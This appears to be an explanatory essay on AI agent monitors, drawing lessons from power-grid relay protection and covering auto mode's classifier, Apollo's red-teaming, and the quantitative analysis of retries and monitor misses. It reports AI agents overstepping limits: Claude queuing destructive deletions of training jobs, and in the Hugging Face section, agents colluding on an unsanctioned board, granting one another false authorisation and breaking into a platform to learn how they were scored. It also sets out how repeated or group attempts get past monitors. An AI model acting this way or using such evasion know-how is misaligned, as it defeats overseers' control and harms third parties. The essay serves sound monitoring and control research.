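Accurate error rates don't show that acting on an alarm improves the outcome. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated robots, each controlled by a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. It saved the simulation at regular points during 1,562 runs, then restarted from those points more than 128,000 times to compare the effects of different responses.

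The value of an alarm depended on the response available. In the main test of one model, 66 of 481 runs failed. In 14 of those 66, there was a point from which the robot had a good chance of succeeding if it carried on. When the robot could also follow a fixed recovery routine, in which it paused, released any object it was holding and drew back, the number rose to 34. With a deliberately weakened version of the same model, 50 of 51 failures were recoverable without the routine, but only 43 were when it was available.

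Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated when it is worth stopping a run and starting again. Alarms pay for themselves only if the false-alarm rate among successful runs is below

failures per success × share of failures detected × saving per correct alarm / cost per false alarm.

The analysis set the penalty for a reset at 1 and the time for a typical successful run at 0.1. A failing run would have reached its time limit anyway, so a correct alarm saved only the remaining time, worth about 0.09. A false alarm ended a run that would have succeeded and lost about 1.24, almost 14 times as much. There were 0.16 failures for every success, and the monitor detected 88% of them, so resetting on its alarms was worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate was below about 1%. The actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at once would have needed a rate below about 3%,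 or a little over 2% with the other robot model.

The monitors scored favourably on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but when measured by cost, none of the 15 combinations of monitor and test showed a benefit over never intervening. The comparisons overlap, so these counts aren't independent evidence. The detection and timing scores were favourable partly because every failure was a timeout, so a score based only on a run's length separated failures from successes perfectly without detecting anything going wrong.

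The monitors also produced more false alarms on new data than intended. The researchers had chosen thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate, but one monitor averaged 26.5% on tasks that were new to it. An operator that chooses a threshold on old data should therefore measure the false-block rate again on new data.

These results come from simulations with assumed costs, in which failures only wasted time. A monitor could help more when failures were common, and one reduced costs slightly in a test where 34% of runs failed. Stopping an AI agent before it destroys data can save far more than stopping a failing robot a few seconds early.

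The same formula applies to auto mode. If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, a miss is as bad as 99 false blocks, and the classifier catches 83% of harmful actions, then its false-block rate has to stay below about 0.8%. The measured rate of 0.4% meets that limit, and would still be low enough at any miss rate from 9% to 30%. At a miss rate of 81%, however, the limit would drop to 0.19%, and the harm from false blocks would outweigh the harm the classifier prevents. Choosing a representative test set therefore matters more here than collecting enough cases.

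### Apollo Research's retest of auto mode

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shows how an operator can reset a monitor and check the result. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks.

Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public or private. It also added explicit rules that distinguish secrets from other confidential information and specify where each may go. Sending code to a repository can be routine or a leak depending on who can read it, so adjusting the classifier's threshold could not have made up for the missing information.

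Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. This matters because a developer can easily fix the cases it has been shown without improving on others. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

If the separate set also started at 12%, the old version would have missed 120 of every 1,000 attacks. The new version would catch 60 of these but miss about 18 that the old version caught, leaving about 78 misses. The new version is therefore better unless the attacks it newly misses are, on average, more than about three times as harmful as those it newly catches. An operator has to compare the two versions case by case to identify these attacks, because the overall rate shows only the net change.

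Anthropic didn't publish a false-block rate from the retest. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from more accurate classification and how much from stricter blocking. Anthropic also cautions that the 7% miss rate applies to attacks built to defeat the classifier, not to real traffic.

Earlier experiments show why both error rates need to be measured. Anthropic tried a version of the classifier that received only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages. It had the lowest miss rate of the versions tested, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic also tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to stop it from accepting vague words as consent, but found no version that did more good than harm.

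Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists questions that any developer of such a monitor faces, including whether to block a risky change when the agent writes it or only when the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early causes more false blocks, while waiting leaves fewer chances to intervene. Apollo expects to repeat its red-teaming campaigns whenever a developer releases a new version of its monitor or the risk from the monitored models rises.

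### How the grid learns from its errors

When relays open a breaker, the North American utility that owns the equipment has to determine whether the protection worked correctly, and reports misoperations to NERC every quarter. Other engineers then check the reports. Hanson (2025), in *2024 Misoperations Report Highlights and Trends*, describes closed meetings in the western region where a committee flags unclear or incorrect submissions for correction.

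Each report assigns a cause, such as incorrect settings, relay failure, a design error or a mistake during installation. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) names incorrect settings and relay failures as the most common causes from 2020 to 2024. The proportions vary widely between regions. In the western grid, incorrect settings caused 41% of misoperations in 2024, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). ReliabilityFirst, whose region covers parts of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic, attributes 23 of 133 misoperations there (17%) to incorrect settings.

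The remedy for an error depends on its cause, since new settings won't fix a broken relay. This also applies to the misses that Ji and colleagues found. No change to the classifier could have stopped the 51 edits that never reached it, whereas the 64 actions it misjudged call for better context or a better model. Operators of AI monitors could sort their own errors by cause in a similar way, with separate categories for timeouts and for correct verdicts that the software failed to enforce.

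ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) warns that errors with no known cause are likely to recur. It also describes pressure to restore power quickly after a trip, before engineers have diagnosed the cause, which can lead to another trip. A company that restarts an agent after an unexplained block takes a similar risk.

Regional bodies share what they learn from one utility with others. Members of ReliabilityFirst's protection committee present instructive cases to one another each quarter. The Midwest Reliability Organization met individually with the companies responsible for about 80% of its region's misoperations, as its *Addressing misoperations risk through data quality outreach and collaboration* describes. In ReliabilityFirst's region, yearly misoperations fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. ReliabilityFirst believes the quarterly reviews helped, but utilities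 were also replacing old equipment during those years.

An error rate can rise because the total number of cases falls. In the north-eastern region, the relay misoperation rate rose in 2024 partly because relays had fewer occasions to operate, and NERC considers that decline a good sign in itself. Similarly, if agents become safer, the share of an AI monitor's blocks that are wrong will rise, because there will be fewer harmful actions to block.

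### The retuning cycle

A utility that keeps careful records can still overreact to the latest error, as in the cycle of more and less sensitive settings that Pond and colleagues describe. A single event is weak evidence of how often an error happens. One failure to trip in five years is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 200 years to one a year. A few years without an error are equally weak evidence that a change worked. AI operators are also tempted to overreact after a widely reported incident or a wave of complaints, but their monitors make thousands of decisions a day, so they can measure at least the false-block rate before and after a change.

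One way to break the cycle is to test every proposed setting on a saved set of past misses and false blocks. A change prompted by a miss then has to pass the cases that once caused false blocks, and vice versa. The operator should add new cases regularly and keep some hidden from the people who tune the monitor, as Apollo did.

Limiting a change to the places that need it also helps. After the unnecessary trip on line 313 in Massachusetts, the investigators recommended evaluating echo logic separately for each line, because some lines need it to clear faults. An AI operator can likewise tighten the rules for database commands after its monitor misses a deletion, without changing other settings.

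### Settings that change with conditions

Modern relays can store several groups of settings and switch between them. Pond and colleagues give an example from local distribution lines, where small branches have fuses. In normal weather, a fault on a branch blows its fuse, so only the customers on that branch lose power, and a crew soon replaces the fuse.

During a storm, there aren't enough crews to do this quickly, so the utility can switch to settings that open a breaker further up the line before the fuse has time to melt. If the fault is temporary, such as a branch brushing against a wire, it clears while the power is off, and the breaker closes again. The breaker may try this several times. On the last attempt the fast settings are off, so a permanent fault blows the fuse. More customers have a brief interruption, but fewer wait hours for a crew. The control centre can make the switch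 remotely, or a local weather station can trigger it automatically.

An AI operator could prepare groups of settings in the same way, with a stricter group for the first weeks after a model update or for times when no reviewer is on duty. The operator can use the expected-cost rule to decide how far to move the settings. The operator should test each group in advance and log every switch, because a monitor left in the wrong group would be the kind of hidden failure that engineers fear in relays.

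### Which practices AI operators have adopted

Anthropic already follows several of the grid's practices. It keeps an internal log of incidents in which agents misbehaved, publishes both error rates for auto mode, and has had outsiders retest the classifier. It has also described harmful actions that auto mode stopped while its own staff were using it. In one case, Claude tried to end processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

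Such near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters and reveal similar weaknesses. Other high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because it defines a serious incident as one that has already caused harm. On the power grid, by contrast, a misoperation counts even if no customer loses power.

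Regularly resetting a monitor against a documented standard is still mostly a proposal. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that operators write down how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate and record how many occur, but they don't propose specific limits. They also recommend logging and validating each decision, and recalibrating thresholds both at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after model updates or large shifts in use.

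Other fields do set numerical targets for error rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing alone, because that would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe.

A more modest limit for an AI monitor can be tested. Suppose an operator will tolerate a miss rate of 5% on planted cases. If the monitor catches all of 59 randomly chosen cases, the operator can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 5%. But a good monitor with a true miss rate of 2% would fail this test about 70% of the time, because a single miss fails it. A test with 181 cases that allows up to four misses gives the operator the same protection against a bad monitor, and the good one passes about 70% of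 the time.

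## When the monitored AI adapts to its monitor

The analogy with the power grid is weakest when the monitored AI can adapt. The grid's methods mostly rely on past failures being a good guide to future ones, and a short circuit behaves the same whether or not a relay has detected it. An AI agent, however, finds out that a monitor has blocked it, often with the reason, and then chooses what to do next.

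### Repeated attempts

In Anthropic's March 2026 test, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of real harmful actions. If each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n attempts passed would be

1 − 0.83ⁿ.

For three attempts, that is 43%. Because the 17% comes from only 52 cases, the true figure for three attempts could be from about 26% to 65%, even if the attempts are independent.

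Real attempts aren't independent, which can raise or lower the result. An agent that repeats a command gives the classifier nearly the same input, so it will probably get the same verdict, and its chance of success stays close to 17% however often it tries. But if the agent changes its approach after each denial, later attempts may be more likely to pass than the first. The table shows how much this dependence matters.

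| Assumption | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every retry gets the same verdict | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Half of harmful aims always get the same verdict, and attempts at the rest are independent | 17% | 30% | 57% |
| All attempts are independent | 17% | 43% | 98% |
| Each denial raises the next attempt's chance by half | 17% | 62% | 100% |

Agents working on ordinary tasks often repeat a blocked call without changing it. *MENTOR* (2026), a study of safeguards for tool-using agents, describes agents that made the same blocked call several times and got the same explanation each time. The safeguard, a language model, had a record of the calls the agent had carried out but not of its blocked calls. With another safeguard, a repeated call changed from blocked to allowed only once in all the runs in one domain.

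Agents repeat blocked calls less often when a denial comes with an explanation. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), an experiment with five models, adding an explanation cut blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents also recovered from 9.1% of denials, up from 5.5%, by meeting the missing requirement and making the call again. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, but that increase could be due to chance.

When the monitor denies an action, Codex finds a safer alternative more than half the time. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, it stopped to ask the user in the remaining cases.

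None of this shows what an agent with a harmful aim would do. An explanation that helps a well-meaning agent find a permitted route can also help a harmful agent learn what the monitor blocks. Operators can probably accept this risk for most denials, since false blocks are so much more common than correct ones. For the few actions that no user may approve, operators could have the monitor refuse without giving details.

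Auto mode limits an agent to three denials in a row and twenty in a session. If every retry gets the same verdict, these limits save time but don't make the agent safer. If the attempts vary, the limit of three reduces the risk, but based on the table, an agent still has a 43% to 62% chance of succeeding before reaching it. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a miss rate per attempt under 1.7% for three independent attempts, or under 0.26% for twenty. For irreversible actions, an operator should therefore consider stopping the agent at the first denial.

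A block is also evidence about the agent. If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, and the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, a blocked action has about a 2% chance of being harmful. If the classifier then blocks a second attempt at the same aim, the chance rises to 81%, assuming it blocks harmless retries at the same 0.4% rate. If it instead blocks half of all harmless retries, the chance is only about 3%. The operator therefore can't tell how strongly a second block suggests harm without measuring how often false blocks repeat.

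An operator could also make the monitor stricter after a denial. Suppose auto mode let its fast filter alone decide on retries. The filter misses 6.6% of real harmful actions, so the chance that at least one of three independent attempts passes would fall from 43% to 28%. But an action is falsely blocked only if the filter has already flagged it, so the filter would probably flag a similar harmless retry too. Many users would then have to step in, which may be acceptable for deleting production data but not for everyday commands.

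### Harm that depends on permission

Engineers can define a fault by measurement, but whether an agent's action is harmful often depends on what the user has permitted. This dependence causes auto mode's most common kind of miss, in which the classifier recognises the danger but misjudges consent. In some cases Anthropic examined, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as approval of the new one.

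The expected-cost rule still applies, but the probability of harm now has two parts. Let d be the probability that an action would do damage if the user didn't want it, and a the probability that the user authorised it. If authorised actions count as harmless, the probability of harm is

p = d × (1 − a).

With a threshold of 1% and a d of 95%, the monitor should allow the action only if the user's consent is at least about 99% likely. A vague request that makes consent 90% likely leaves a 9.5% probability of harm, so the monitor should not allow the action even though the user probably agreed to it.

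Codex handles one form of consent more strictly, a user's decision to overrule a denial. According to OpenAI, the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. This prevents one approval from becoming a general permission for similar actions, but users see more prompts.

Organisations also differ in what they permit. By default, auto mode's classifier treats only the code repository the agent is working in as trusted, and each organisation can add its own domains, storage and internal services. An upload that is routine at one company may be a leak at another. A miss rate measured at one company therefore may not hold at another, even with the same agent and classifier.

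Consent becomes harder to trace when one agent gives work to another. A subagent receives the main agent's instruction in place of a message from the user, so any task it gets appears authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks a task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's own words.

### Why a monitor can weaken as models change

Training can make a monitor less effective even if no agent tries to evade it. Suppose a model's agents attempt 100 harmful actions, of which the monitor catches 83 and misses 17. The developer then uses the caught cases to train the next model, which eliminates nine-tenths of them. About 25 harmful actions remain, and the same monitor still misses 17. Its miss rate has risen from 17% to 67%, although no more harm gets through than before. Blocked actions have fallen from 83 to about 8, so an operator that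 counted only those would wrongly conclude that its agents had become ten times safer.

A developer can keep one monitor's verdicts out of training, so that it still has a check that training hasn't taught the AI to evade. The developer also needs new test cases, because the kinds of harm change. Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier mainly for agents that overstep while trying to help or that misjudge an action's effects, since those were the cases it had seen. It said at the time that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice.

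Capabilities matter too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Even an unchanged model can behave differently from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, with the usual source of randomness turned off where possible, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing it, and there is still a 33% chance that five tests all miss it. The study excluded adversarial attacks, so this variation arises without any adaptation to a monitor.

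### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards, and it intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in about five days. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark scored their work, because many had been given impossible tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.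 The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI to read the records, so the exact counts are uncertain.

Together, the agents reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think a single long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Monitoring each agent for signs that it was pursuing its own task improperly would have been a poor way to understand this behavior, because part of the benefit went to other agents.

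The agents' failures were also strongly correlated. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Its share fell to about 5% by the day of the main attack as other coordinators became more active, so stopping it alone would probably not have been enough.

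Limits on individual agents do little against such a group. With a limit of three denials in a row, 700 agents could collect 1,400 denials before the limit stopped any of them. If each agent made only one attempt, with an independent 1% chance of passing, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeded and could share what it had found. The monitor's miss rate would have to be about 1 in 14,000 to keep that chance below 5%.

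Agents can also give one another false permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because this seemed unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took that as authorisation. A few other agents refused to take part, but they couldn't stop the rest.

OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on these evaluations, so the break-in is not a fair test of monitors that judge single actions. The company later found that Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the actions. It also says its current monitors of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

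The company had early warnings that nobody connected. In late May, one team noticed an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared internal service. The staff who handled the outage didn't know how significant the messages were. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July, the agents had set up a new board.

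A group-level monitor could combine such signs. Suppose 1% of harmless agents trigger a weak warning on a given day. Among 1,200 agents, about 12 warnings would be normal, but 40 would almost never occur by chance, even though no single warning would justify a response. A broken server could also set off 40 warnings at once, so a sensible first response would be to cut the connections between the agents and investigate. Halting all the agents would be justified only if further evidence pointed to harm.

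*MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a design with some safeguards on each agent and others on the whole system. Each violation leads to feedback for the agent, a request for the user's confirmation, or a block, and the strictest verdict applies. Using the strictest verdict reduces missed interventions but increases false blocks. For example, ten independent safeguards that each block 0.4% of harmless actions would together block 3.9% of them.

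Since the break-in, OpenAI has been isolating its test environments more strictly, so that compromising one service alone doesn't give access to the internet or other internal networks. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluation that involves tool use. Such monitoring also needs outside testing. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

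### How much of the analogy survives

Grid engineers could fairly reply that the grid isn't passive either. Loads change by the hour, and one failure makes others more likely. Barnes and colleagues cite research that attributes 70% of simultaneous losses of two grid elements to relay misoperations. In southern Idaho in 1995, a fault on one line caused a parallel line to trip wrongly. A third line then overloaded and tripped, and customers drawing several gigawatts lost power.

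Engineers also have to deal with unnoticed defects. Digital relays test themselves, but these tests don't detect wrong settings, and technicians sometimes forget to restore settings after maintenance. One proposed remedy, which resembles a group-level monitor, collects the measurements from a whole substation, compares them with a model of how the substation should behave, and discards any that don't fit. All of these methods can work on a grid that changes.

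A hidden defect in a power grid's protective relay does damage only when a fault happens to expose it, usually on a neighbouring line or in a nearby substation. AI agents, however, can search for defects in a monitor and share what they find, regardless of distance. Operators have to limit the agents' reach through network isolation and narrow credentials.

| Method | Does it carry over? | What has to change |
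|---|---|---|
| Threshold based on the cost of each error | Yes | The probability of harm has to include doubt about consent and any earlier denials |
| Combining monitors | Partly | At least one monitor needs evidence that the agents can't influence |
| Time budget | Yes | The clock may start with a warning about a different agent |
| Graded responses | Yes | Limits on denials have to cover groups as well as single agents |
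| Miss rate from past cases | Partly | The rate holds only for the models and attacks in the test, so each new model needs a retest |
| Review of every error | Yes | Reviewers have to look for links between agents and between incidents |

Fault trees need the biggest change. Schweitzer and colleagues multiplied the failure probabilities of separate relay schemes, which makes sense when failures coincide by chance. Two independent AI monitors that each miss 17% of harmful actions would both miss only 2.9% of them. But an agent that made 20 different attempts would have a 44% chance of getting at least one past both. Sandboxes and credentials that can't reach production data don't depend on judging each attempt, so they are more useful against an adaptive agent than multiplying the probabilities suggests.
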